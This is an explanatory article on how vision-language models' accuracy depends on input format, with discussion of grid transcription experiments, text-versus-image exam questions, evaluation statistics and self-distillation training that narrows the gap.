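# How AI vision and reasoning depend on the format of the input

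## What it means to give a model the same content in another format

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. A user can often give it the same content in different forms, called formats, such as by typing out a table or photographing it, or by describing a pile of blocks or showing a picture of it. The usual formats are plain text, structured text (such as a table or a list of coordinates), flat images, and perspective images, which show solid objects from one viewpoint. Some models also accept point clouds, which record the surfaces of a scene as a set of points with three-dimensional coordinates and often colours. Models often solve a problem in one format and fail it in another, so researchers test the same problem in two formats to find out how much of a score depends on the problem and how much on the format.

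Take a grid of four rows and four columns. As a number matrix, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red, it looks like this:

```
0 0 0 2
0 0 2 0
0 2 0 0
2 0 0 1
```

A model can be given the same four-by-four grid as a sentence or as a picture. The sentence could be "The grid is black, except for a red diagonal from the top right corner to the bottom left and a blue cell in the bottom right corner." The picture would be a black square with a diagonal row of red squares across it and a blue square in the bottom right corner.

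Anyone who has the matrix, the sentence or the picture can produce the other two, but each is useful for different things. The matrix is the quickest place to look up the third cell of the second row. The sentence contains the word "diagonal", but a reader has to rebuild the grid to find the colour of a particular cell. In the picture, a reader can see the red line at a glance, and could do so just as easily in a thirty-by-thirty grid. A language model receives the matrix as a single sequence, with 2s at positions 4, 7, 10 and 13. To find the diagonal, it has to work out that steps of three, in rows of four, lead down and to the left.

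*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Two cells that touch vertically in a picture of the grid may be dozens of text units apart when the grid is written as a list. In the three models compared, pictures worked better for finding the rule and lists for applying it cell by cell.

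### Equal information, unequal work

*Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) distinguishes two senses of "the same content." Two formats are informationally equivalent if a reader can derive everything in each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if, in addition, the same conclusions are about as easy to draw from each. The matrix and the picture above are informationally equivalent, but not computationally equivalent for a person looking for the diagonal. *Informational Equivalence but Computational Differences?* (2024) traces the distinction to a dispute among psychologists in the 1970s over whether the mind holds image-like representations.

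On this account, how easy a format is to use depends as much on the reader as on the format. Larkin and Simon split problem solving into search, recognition and inference. In a list, a reader searches item by item, and the facts needed for one step may be far apart, whereas a diagram groups facts by location. Recognition differs even more between formats. Plotting a table of coordinates makes a smooth curve, a peak or a jump obvious, though the table already contained every number. They thought inference depends much less on format once the reader has the relevant facts.

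How easy a format is to use depends partly on the reader. In Larkin and Simon's chess example, an expert sees an open file, a column of empty squares, where a novice sees single empty squares and would have to trace the column. Similarly, someone who fluently reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Latin letters struggles with Russian in Latin letters, although the transcription loses almost nothing. Larkin and Simon supposed that training could remove this kind of difficulty, but that it would require learning a new set of recognition rules for the new notation. A VLM that grew out of a language model, with images added later, is plausibly in the same position as the person reading Russian in Latin letters.

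A gap in performance between formats does not by itself mean the model is defective, since people have such gaps too. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, call this the representational effect and give the example that 73 × 27 is easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII.

Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, measured how format affects performance on logic problems. Each problem combined two "or" statements. In one example, Raphael is in Tacoma or Julia is in Atlanta (or both), and Julia is in Atlanta or Paul is in Philadelphia (or both). Five situations fit these premises, and a valid conclusion has to hold in all of them. Forty-eight Princeton undergraduates solved four such problems each. Half of the students worked from sentences, and the other half from a drawing in which shapes standing for people fit into slots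 standing for cities. Students with the drawing reached a correct conclusion 74% of the time and took 99 seconds on average, compared with 46% and 135 seconds for those with sentences.

In an earlier experiment in the same work, diagrams that marked "or" with an arbitrary symbol did not help. Students got 28% right from the diagrams and 32% from the sentences. The later drawing helped because it laid out the alternatives that a reader of the sentences has to construct mentally. A comparison of "text" with "image" is therefore always a comparison of a particular text with a particular image, and another drawing of the same facts might reverse the result.

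The effect does not require pictures. In *The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes* (Zhang, 1993), 80 students played one of four disguised versions of noughts and crosses against a computer. In one version, players took turns picking numbers from 1 to 9, and three numbers adding up to 15 won. This is the same game because the nine numbers can be arranged in a magic square, whose rows, columns and diagonals all add up to 15. Far fewer students learned to force a draw reliably with the numbers than in a version that used circles joined by lines.

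The comparison with people is limited. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, note that humans read all text by eye, whereas current models process typed text and pictures through separate pathways. For a person, a typed question and a clear photograph of it are practically the same format. A model that answers them differently has a weakness with no close human counterpart, which a user who photographs a question has no reason to expect.

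### When two versions really match

These comparisons assume that both versions contain the same information, which experimenters have to ensure. Pairings can easily go wrong, as IsoBench, a collection of problems that each come as text and as image, shows. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), a study of how models explain their own use of text and images, uses two of its tasks. One asks whether a function is even, odd or neither, and gives either a formula or a graph. IsoBench also offers the function as program code, but *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* avoids that version because a gap between code and graph might come from an advantage of code over ordinary notation, not from the use of images. The other task asks for the maximum flow through a network, given as a matrix or a drawing. The drawing marks the start and end nodes by colour, which a matrix cannot do, so the question has to name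 the colours when the model gets the drawing.

A graph never contains everything in a formula, because it shows a limited range at a limited resolution, but it usually contains enough to answer the question asked. Most experiments make formats equivalent in this practical sense.

Conversion can also add information or do part of the solver's work. Replacing colors with numbers, for example, adds an order, because 2 is larger than 1 but red is not larger than blue. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) discusses a well-known conversion of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, into rows of digits, and claims only that the digits "arguably" preserve what the test demands. That caution seems right, because whoever writes the digits has already decided which features of the shapes matter, and noticing those features is part of the visual puzzle.

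Making two formats equivalent is even harder with solid objects. A photograph of stacked blocks doesn't show the blocks hidden at the back, while a list of block positions includes them. If a model does worse with the photograph, the missing blocks may be the whole reason.

### From characters, pixels and points to vectors

The same content in two formats becomes two different inputs inside the model, even when the two versions match perfectly. The model converts every format into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers that its layers process, but the conversion differs by format, and each conversion can lose detail in its own way.

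Text goes through the fewest steps to reach the model. A fixed program called a tokeniser cuts the string of characters into tokens, which are entries in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of words and word fragments. The model looks up a learned vector for each token, adds information about its position, and passes the sequence through its layers. Tokenising normally loses no characters, since joining the tokens gives back the original string, but it can obscure the text's structure. The model does not receive the letters inside a token as separate items. A run of digits such as 0002 may become one token or several, so columns that line up on the screen need not line up in the sequence. Spaces or commas between the cells usually prevent this but make the input longer. The model receives two-dimensional layout only as distance along the sequence, as in the positions 4, 7, 10 and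 13 above.

An image passes through more stages:

1. Software resizes the image to dimensions the model accepts, which can blur small print and thin lines.
2. The encoder cuts it into square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels with three colour values each makes 588 numbers, which the encoder turns into a vector.
3. The encoder's layers exchange information between patches, so that each vector also reflects its surroundings.
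4. A connector maps the results into the vector space of the language model. Many connectors also merge neighbouring patches, often four into one.

The image becomes visual tokens, which enter the language model alongside the tokens of the question. All six open models that Sun and colleagues tested follow this general plan.

An image encoder can lose detail when a grid is given to it as a picture. ARC grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, or 900 cells. An encoder that takes 336 by 336 pixels in patches of 14 by 14, a common size in earlier open models, produces only 576 patches. Each cell is about 11 pixels wide, so the borders of patches and cells do not line up, and a single vector has to record the colours and positions of parts of several cells. Larger images ease the problem. Visual tokens can still hold a lot of text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues,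 2025) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-OCR packed the content of ten text tokens into one visual token and recovered the text with 97% accuracy. That is ample for the gist of a page but may not be enough for a long column of figures.

Image and text encoders also differ in which items they represent as similar. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compared the similarities that separately trained encoders assign to pictures and to the captions of those pictures. These similarities differed about three times as much between an image encoder and a text encoder as between two encoders of the same kind. Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so some of this difference comes from the content rather than the format.

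Point clouds need their own encoder, and a language model with an encoder for three-dimensional input is called a 3D LLM. Designs vary, but a typical encoder first reduces the cloud to a fixed number of points, often a few thousand, then groups neighbouring points into clusters or into small cubes called voxels. A small network turns each group into a vector that does not depend on the order in which the points are listed, because the points have no inherent order. Further layers combine the groups, and a connector passes the result to the language model, much as with images.

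A point cloud can lose detail before it reaches the encoder. A scanner records only surfaces in its line of sight, so the scan has holes behind furniture. Thinning the cloud then removes small features. A room of 5 by 4 metres with a 2.5-metre ceiling has 85 square metres of floor, walls and ceiling. If 8,192 points are spread evenly over that area, each square metre gets fewer than a hundred, and a coffee mug gets two or three. That is too few to show the lettering on the mug, which would be visible in a decent photograph. But the cloud contains distances and sizes, which a model would have to infer from a photograph.

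### Measures for paired items

The simplest measure is the modality gap, which is accuracy on text input minus accuracy on image input for the same items. It is negative when the model does better on images. The gap compares only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which items the model answered correctly in one format but not the other.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 items in text and image formats. It gets 70 right in text and 60 right in image, including 45 that it gets right in both. That leaves 25 items it gets right only in text, 15 it gets right only in image, and 15 it gets wrong in both.

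| | Right in image | Wrong in image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in text | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Wrong in text | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The gap is 10 points, but 40 items change between right and wrong, 25 in one direction and 15 in the other. If success in one format were unrelated to success in the other, we would expect about 42 items to be right in both (70% of 60). The actual number, 45, is only slightly higher. Knowing that this model solved an item as text therefore barely helps predict whether it will solve the same item as an image, and the 10-point gap doesn't show this.

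McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, can assess whether the 10-point gap could be luck. It uses only the items whose result changes between formats. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which applies the test to two ways of scoring the same model, explains that items on which both measurements agree contain no information about a difference between them. With *b* items right only in text and *c* right only in image, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). For the table, this is (25 − 15)² / 40 = 2.5, which is below the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the gap is not significant.

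Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, a correction for small samples that lowers the result to about 2.0. Others calculate the exact probability, as *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) does, by treating each changed item as a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 then occurs about 15% of the time. On 200 items with the same proportions, the statistic would double to 5.0 and exceed the threshold. It would also exceed the threshold on the original 100 items, with accuracies still at 70 and 60, if every item solved in image were also solved in text. Only 10 items would then change, all in the same direction, and the statistic would be 10.

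Agreement is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer in both formats, right or wrong. Van Sprang and colleagues extend it to three formats (text, image and a mixture of the two) and count a question only if all three answers match. They also take the questions that a model solves in at least one format and report the share that it fails to solve in at least one other. For the table above, that share is 40 out of 85, or 47%.

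Published agreement figures need careful reading because definitions of agreement differ. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a test of everyday cultural knowledge, reports an average agreement of 62.53% between text and picture questions, but models were right in both formats only 42.19% of the time. GPT-4o's agreement of 66.29% equals the items it got right in both formats (60.83%) plus those it got wrong in both (5.46%, by subtraction), so two different wrong answers evidently count as agreement. By that rule, the model in the table has 60 items in agreement. If agreement required the same answer in both formats, the count would be between 45 and 60, depending on how many of the model's 15 double failures were the same mistake.

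### Scoring rules, baselines and controls

Scoring rules can magnify a small loss of accuracy. Exact match, the usual rule for puzzles whose answer is a whole grid, counts an answer as correct only if every part is correct. If a model got each cell right 99% of the time, with errors falling independently, it would complete a 10-by-10 grid without error in 37% of cases and a 20-by-20 grid in fewer than 2%. Slightly less accurate reading of images than of text could therefore produce a large gap between the two formats on a benchmark.

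When a model scores close to chance, the level that guessing would earn, a small gap between formats can hide a difference. In the experiments of van Sprang and colleagues, the small model DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored 29.5% in text and 25.3% in image on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question and so a chance level of 25%. Its text score was only 4.5 points above chance, so the small drop doesn't show that the model is robust to the change of format. For open-ended tasks, researchers have to calculate the chance level. For its sliding-block puzzles, *MentisOculi* (2026) uses the probability that six random moves reach the goal at any point. The models it tested scored below that level on the hardest puzzles.

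A blind baseline is a model's score when it gets the question without the image or scene. If a question mentions a kitchen, the model may guess that there is a sink, because kitchens usually have one. Such background knowledge can put a model well above chance, so comparing its score with chance doesn't show how much the picture helped. If the model scores 50% blind and 55% with the picture, the picture added five points.

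In the transcription check, the model writes out what an image contains, so that researchers can tell reading errors from reasoning errors. Van Sprang and colleagues count the characters inserted, deleted or replaced in the transcript, divide by the length of the original, and compare answers only on questions that the model transcribed perfectly. Sun and colleagues also feed the transcript back to the model as a new text question. If accuracy recovers, the image contained the necessary information and the model could extract it, so the loss arose when the model had to read and solve at the same time.

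Transcripts have limits as evidence. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (2026), on how models reason about diagrams, points out that a transcript can be well-formed and close to the original but omit the one relation the answer depends on. Serious errors elsewhere may not affect the answer. Sun and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.238, between the error rate of transcripts and accuracy on images. A perfect transcript also shows only that the model can read the image when asked to transcribe it, and the model may read less carefully when asked to solve a problem. Transcripts are also easier to check for some formats than for others. One can compare the transcript of a page or a grid with the original, but a furnished room has no complete written version to compare with.

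All these measures describe performance, the score on a test. Competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, take the two terms from cognitive science and stress that either can occur without the other. In their experiments on grid puzzles, accuracy overstated models' ability when the puzzles were given as text and understated it when they were given as images. A model may reach the right answer through an accidental pattern that the designers overlooked. It may also infer the right rule from a picture but miscount the columns when it writes out the answer, and score the same zero as a model that never found the rule.

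## Grids drawn with characters or with filled squares

In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) asked three VLMs only to transcribe which cells were filled in fifteen grids of 15 by 15 cells. Levental drew each grid in two versions. One used a full stop for every empty cell and a hash sign (`#`) for every filled one, in a typewriter-style font. The other used white and black squares without gridlines, so neighbouring black cells merged into one dark area.

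Both versions were image files, so the model processed the characters and the squares alike as pixels through its image encoder. Any difference in score therefore cannot come from the separate pathway for typed text. Both versions also contain the same information about the same 225 cells.

The number of filled cells ranged from 24 in Grid 1 (10.7%) to 94 in Grid 15 (41.8%). Levental ran the experiment, published in February 2026, on the chat websites of Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Thinking. He gave the models five grids at a time, told them not to use code, and used a separate session for each version.

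### Scores for characters and squares

Most cells are empty, so a poor transcription can still get most cells right. F1 is a stricter score that looks only at the filled cells. It combines precision, the share of the cells marked as filled that really are filled, with recall, the share of the filled cells that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a 10-by-10 grid has 20 filled cells, and a model marks 16 cells as filled, 12 of them correctly. Precision is 12/16, or 75%, recall is 12/20, or 60%, and F1 is 67%. Accuracy is 88%, because 12 of the 100 cells are wrong (4 wrongly marked and 8 missed). A blank answer would have 80% accuracy but an F1 of zero.

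| Model | Version | Cell accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Characters | 90.6% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| | Squares with gridlines | 64.9% | 33.6% | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| | Squares | 66.9% | 34.5% | 25.9% | 29.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Characters | 91.3% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| | Squares | 65.9% | 37.1% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | Characters | 83.9% | 63.1% | 62.5% | 62.8% |
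| | Squares | 73.3% | 50.8% | 20.0% | 28.7% |

Claude's F1 was 54 points lower on squares than on characters, ChatGPT's 45 points lower and Gemini's 34.

The scores on squares are weaker than they look, because some trivial answers would have roughly matched or beaten them. Judging by the figures in the table, about 27% of all cells were filled, so a blank answer would have been right on 73% of cells, about as many as Gemini and more than the other two models. Marking every cell as filled would have given an F1 of about 42%, higher than any of the three models. Marking as many cells as Claude did, but at random, would have given an F1 of about 23%, not far below Claude's actual 29.6%.

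However, F1 gives no credit for near misses. If a model copies a vertical black bar but places it one column too far to the right, its F1 is zero. A low score can therefore mean that the model got the shape right but the position wrong.

Claude's errors were partly of this kind. It marked an average of 45 cells per grid where 60 were filled, and the marks were usually in roughly the right region but in the wrong cells. On dense grids, ChatGPT marked 112 to 133 cells where only 78 to 94 were filled, so its clusters spread beyond their real borders. It also wrote some rows with 16 or 17 characters, and an extra character shifts everything after it in the row.

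Gemini had the highest average F1 on the five sparsest grids of squares, at 68.0%, against 44.3% for ChatGPT and 30.2% for Claude. From Grid 6 on, Gemini filled its answers with the same L-shaped pattern whatever the picture showed, and its F1 fell to between 5% and 20%. On grids of characters, it failed in a similar way only from Grid 11 on, producing crosses and shapes like the letters E and H.

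Levental attributes Gemini's breakdowns to the density of the grids, but the cause may have been the amount of material already in the session. The models received the grids, which were numbered by density, in batches of five. If the batches followed the numbering, both breakdowns began at the start of a new batch. In a second, worse run, Gemini broke down at a density of 21%, which also corresponds to Grid 6.

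### Unicode squares and digits inside squares

In a follow-up, Levental tested two versions that fall between characters and plain squares. One used the Unicode characters for a white and a black square. The other kept the plain squares but added a white 1 inside each black cell and a light grey 0 inside each white cell. The follow-up covered only three grids, with densities of 10.7%, 24.0% and 40.0%. The table gives the F1 for each grid in that order, and the values for the two original versions are approximate.

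| Version | Claude Opus 4.6 | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 95 / 85 / 75 | 95 / 85 / 75 | 100 / 85 / 63 |
| Digits inside squares | 100 / 65.4 / 82.4 | 59.6 / 51.5 / 48.4 | 100 / 88.3 / 80.2 |
| Unicode squares | 70.8 / 75.0 / 64.3 | 72.3 / 69.2 / 76.7 | 50.0 / 85.2 / 78.5 |
| Plain squares | 45 / 30 / 20 | 44 / 30 / 30 | 68 / 15 / 10 |

Both new versions beat plain squares in every case but one. On the sparsest grid, Gemini did better with plain squares than with Unicode squares.

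ChatGPT scored higher with digits than with plain squares on all three grids, and its combined F1 was 51.1% with digits, against about 39% with plain squares. Levental claims that the digits made ChatGPT worse, and infers that its handling of text and of images can interfere with each other, but these figures don't support that. Digits did help ChatGPT much less than they helped Claude and Gemini, and ChatGPT was the only model that did better with Unicode squares (73.7% combined) than with digits.

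Gemini's combined scores are misleading in a similar way, because its 85.7% with digits covers three grids and its 62.8% with characters covers fifteen. On the three grids that both scores cover, digits were clearly ahead only on the densest.

Finer comparisons are unreliable with so few grids. With digits, Claude scored 17 points higher on the densest grid than on the middle one, although denser grids should be harder. That difference is larger than the 11-point gap between its combined scores for digits and Unicode squares.

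### The text-recognition hypothesis

Levental concludes that VLMs behave as if they had two ways of handling position. On this account, a model reads the characters in a picture in order and uses that order to locate each one. For anything else, it has only a rough impression of position, such as a dark cluster in the upper right. The experiment recorded only the models' answers, so it cannot show whether they work this way internally.

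An older paper, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), supports the same conclusion. It tested how well four models of that time could count the rows and columns of grids. Their average accuracy was 34% when the cells were empty and 60% when the cells contained text.

But the characters may have helped by marking out the cells rather than by being readable as text, and any other mark might have worked as well. In the character version, every empty cell contains a full stop, so a model can count the cells in a gap of six. In the version with squares, the same gap is blank white space. Characters also keep neighbouring filled cells apart, whereas black squares merge.

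Gridlines partly test this alternative, because they mark out the cells without adding text. They raised Claude's F1 by only 3 points, from 29.6% to 32.6%, which is the experiment's best evidence that text itself matters. However, only Claude was tested with gridlines. Drawn circles or stars, which Levental suggests for later work, would be a better test because they would fill the cells much as characters do.

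Levental also considers whether the models' software shrank the images too much. Shrinking is unlikely to explain the gap, because it should damage thin characters more than solid squares. But the chat websites may have processed the images in other ways that affected the two versions differently.

Alternatively, the models may have lost their place while writing a long answer. Levental replies that both versions required the same 15 rows of 15 characters, but the same answer can be harder to write from one picture than from the other. A model copying characters can match each one it writes to one in the picture, but to copy a merged black area it has to work out how many cells the area covers. Asking for the coordinates of the filled cells instead of a full grid would help separate errors of perception from errors of writing, but Levental did not try this.

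### Larger studies and newer models

Larger studies confirm that VLMs misread dense grids, but they also show that some models can read squares without text much better than the fifteen grids suggest. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models pictures of grids whose cells were white, red or blue, assigned a number to each colour, and asked for the matrix of numbers. Proprietary models were tested on 300 grids of each size and open models on 10,000. The table shows the share of matrices that were entirely correct, followed by the share of cells that were correct.

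| Model | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3% / 99.9% | 0% / 65.6% | 0% / 41.5% | 0% / 33.7% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 97.3% / 100% | 94.3% / 100% | 0% / 64.4% | 0% / 34.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% / 100% | 97.3% / 100% | 69.7% / 99.2% | 0% / 87.8% | 0% / 38.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 47.3% / 84.3% | 0% / 35.0% |

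Guessing would get about 33% of cells right, so none of the models did much better than chance once the grid reached 32 × 32. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could locate 144 coloured squares almost without error in a picture with no text. This contradicts a strong form of the text-recognition hypothesis, that models can locate only what they can read.

The results do not directly contradict Levental's, because a 15-by-15 grid falls between the sizes at which GPT-5.2 did very well and very badly. Unlike Levental, Zhang and colleagues used three colours, so fewer neighbouring cells merged, and they asked for one grid at a time. Either difference could partly explain ChatGPT's poor result on black and white squares.

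The pattern of errors in *Grid2Matrix* supports the idea that models lose their place. In two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, accuracy generally fell from left to right and from top to bottom, the order in which a model writes its answer. Their image encoders retained much more of the grid than their answers showed.

More colours also improved accuracy at some grid sizes, even though they give a model more ways to be wrong. On 6-by-6 grids, Qwen3-VL-8B got 70% of cells right with three colours and 82% with ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied colours act as landmarks, and that long stretches of similar cells make it easy to lose one's place. If so, black and white squares are particularly hard. But variety can't fully explain why models did better with characters, because the character grids also used only two symbols.

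A newer model does even better on black and white cells. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, Liu (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on 40 images of grids from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 cells. The model transcribed every image exactly, even at a low reasoning setting. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, scored about 95% with reasoning turned off. But these images were easier than Levental's. The largest had 144 cells, of which 24 were black on average, and many of the black cells formed regular hollow squares. The images also had row and column numbers along the edges, which the models could use as text to locate cells.

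Gemini 3.8 Flash still missed details in larger drawings. In another test, Liu had the model list the lines joining numbered points in 96 drawings. In a single reading, it missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones. It got 57 drawings completely right when it read the same image twice and then checked disagreements in close-up, and 86 when the second reading used a rotated copy. The points had printed numbers, so labels in a picture evidently do not guarantee that a model will find the marks between them.

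Neither *Grid2Matrix* nor *Seeing vs. Counting* includes a version drawn with characters, so neither measures the gap between characters and squares. The estimate of that gap still rests on fifteen grids and three models from early 2026, and the gap may well be smaller in newer models.

Broader evidence also suggests that VLMs do better with things they can name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a marked item in one picture and asked which of four items in another picture matched it. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time with familiar shapes such as stars and circles, but 57.1% of the time with random squiggles. Asking it to reason step by step about the squiggles lowered its accuracy to 37.7%, where chance is 25%. Its descriptions of the squiggles were often wrong and misled it.

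A star is not text, so these results suggest that the advantage of characters may be part of a wider advantage for anything a model can name. The results fit the grid experiment only loosely, because "black square" is also a name, although an individual cell inside a merged black area has none.

Shahgir and colleagues also found that models matched unfamiliar shapes much better after learning arbitrary names for them. Training on the matching task itself improved their performance further, and the models then relied less on names. This suggests that the dependence on words comes from training rather than from a fixed limit of the models' design, at least for matching shapes.

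## Questions and mathematics problems as text or as images

An image of a printed exam question is made up of characters, which VLMs locate much better than plain squares. A model that reads the image correctly has the same words as one given the typed question, so it should score about the same. In March 2026, Sun and colleagues compared the two formats using seven models and seven datasets. On school arithmetic, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.6% with typed questions and 30.7% with images of them, while GPT-5.2 scored 95.8% with typed questions and 96.5% with images.

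Five of the datasets consist only of text: the MMLU exam, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and ARC (school science questions, unrelated to the grid puzzles of the same name). For the image versions, Sun and colleagues drew the text in black on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels. The other two datasets come with real documents. QASPER asks about scientific papers, which the models got as text or as pages of the original PDF, and SQuAD asks about Wikipedia articles, given as text or as screenshots.

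The models answered in five input modes:

- Pure text: the model gets the instruction and the question as typed text.
- Pure image: the model gets a single image that contains the same words, including the instruction.
- Instruction plus image: the instruction comes as typed text and the question as an image.
- One-pass transcription: the model gets the question as an image, and the typed instruction tells it to write out all the text first and then solve the problem in the same answer.
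- Two-pass transcription: the model first only writes out the text. It then gets its own transcript as a new typed question, without the image.

### Results by model and dataset

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K in all five modes.

| Model | Pure text | Pure image | Instruction plus image | One-pass transcription | Two-pass transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
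| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 0% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 18.0% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 0% | 55.1% |

Only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B scored much lower on pure images than on pure text. The other five models' image scores were within a point of their text scores or a few points higher. The losses varied by dataset. On MMLU, InternVL3-8B lost 26 points and Qwen3-VL-8B lost 7. On the school science questions, Pixtral-12B lost 23 points, and no other model lost more than about 3.

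On QASPER, all five models tested did better with images of the PDF pages than with text. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9% to 77.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 30.5% to 64.4%. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the models had seen many such pages in training. In support, they found that scores were lower when the same text was on a plain canvas instead of the original pages. However, they converted only the relevant pages of each paper to images. If the text version was longer, the models also had less to search through when given images.

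Real documents did not always help. On SQuAD, five of six models did worse with Wikipedia screenshots than with text, and GPT-5.2's score dropped from 97.5% to 71.7%.

### Very low scores on typed text

Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only 3.8% and 19.5% of GSM8K problems given as typed text. Scores this low could not fall much further, so the small gains on images don't show that the models handle images well.

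The low scores also understate what the models can do. Pixtral scored 55.1% when it received its own transcript as a typed question. A transcript can't contain more information than the original text, so something else must explain the improvement, probably the wording of the instruction or the answer format that the scoring expected.

Other results suggest the same problem. In one-pass transcription, InternVL3-8B scored 0.4% on MMLU, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Most of its responses must have lacked an answer that the scoring could recognise. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.9% on GSM8K with the instruction inside the image, but 4.5% with the instruction typed. This gap between two image modes is larger than any gap in the table between pure text and pure image.

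The scores therefore depend heavily on whether a set-up gets the model to give a full answer in the expected form. This also weakens two-pass transcription as a control, because the second pass changes more than where the words come from. On the school science questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored over 91% whether the questions were given as text or as images, but 71.5% when it worked from its own transcript.

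### Shorter answers to images

To find the cause of the gap, Sun and colleagues examined the models' wrong answers. GPT-5.2 proposed labels for a first sample of 1,000 errors, and people reviewed the labels and grouped them into categories. The final analysis covers 4,195 errors.

The models wrote much shorter answers when questions were given as images. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 618 characters for typed questions and 32 for images, and Pixtral averaged 115 and 23. Thirty-two characters are enough for a final result but not for the steps of a word problem. Sun and colleagues conclude that image input suppresses step-by-step reasoning, and that this causes most of the gap.

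Transcription errors correlate only weakly with accuracy on images, which fits their conclusion, although they point out that one misread operator can lead to a wrong answer.

The categories of error are weaker evidence. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of all errors on images and 11.1% on text, while the shares of factual errors and reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues infer that images do not impair a model's knowledge or logic. But the total number of errors was higher on images, so a type of error can become more common even if its share stays the same. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B got 6% of the questions wrong as text and 69% wrong as images, so a type of error with the same share in both formats would be more than ten times as common with images.

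### Training a model on its own text answers

If a model can solve a problem as text and merely skips the steps when it gets an image, then training it to write out the steps should close the gap. Sun and colleagues tested this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output:

1. The model answers the training questions of GSM8K or MMLU as typed text, and the researchers save its answers with all their steps.
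2. They discard every answer with a wrong final result.
3. They pair each remaining answer with an image of its question.
4. They train the model to produce the saved answer from the image. The training adjusts only a small set of weights added to the language model, a method called LoRA, and leaves the image encoder unchanged.

After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 92.7% of the test questions from images, up from 30.7%, and 94.1% from text. Training on MMLU instead reduced the gap between its text and image accuracy on GSM8K from 62.9 points to 8.6. This second result is the best evidence for the diagnosis, because MMLU, a general exam, is unlikely to have taught the model school arithmetic. The model must already have had that ability, and its image encoder, which training did not change, must already have been passing on enough of the question.

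The result for InternVL3-8B is harder to interpret. After training on GSM8K, its MMLU score doubled on images, from 33.9% to 68.0%, but also rose on text, from 59.8% to 75.2%. Some of the improvement was therefore general, perhaps in giving answers in the expected form.

Sun and colleagues also varied the training of Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K. When they trained the image encoder along with the language model, accuracy on images was 92.6% if the training data excluded the wrong answers and 91.3% if it included them. The model apparently learned more from the form of a worked answer than from its correctness. Training only the image encoder still raised accuracy to 85.3%. Changing how the model encodes the image can therefore also recover most of the lost accuracy, so the fault need not lie in the language model alone.

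### Fonts and resolution

Sun and colleagues also redrew the questions in inverted colours, in a typewriter-style font and in a handwriting font. Inverted colours and the typewriter-style font did little harm, but the handwriting font lowered accuracy considerably. For a given model and dataset, changing only the font changed accuracy by up to 47 points. Most models kept their accuracy at half the original resolution and lost it quickly below that. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component for handling different resolutions, was unaffected.

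The effect of handwriting is hard to reconcile with the claim that reading is not the problem, because an unusual font makes words harder to recognise and there is no obvious reason it would shorten the reasoning. Reading probably matters little when the print is clean but a great deal when it is hard to read.

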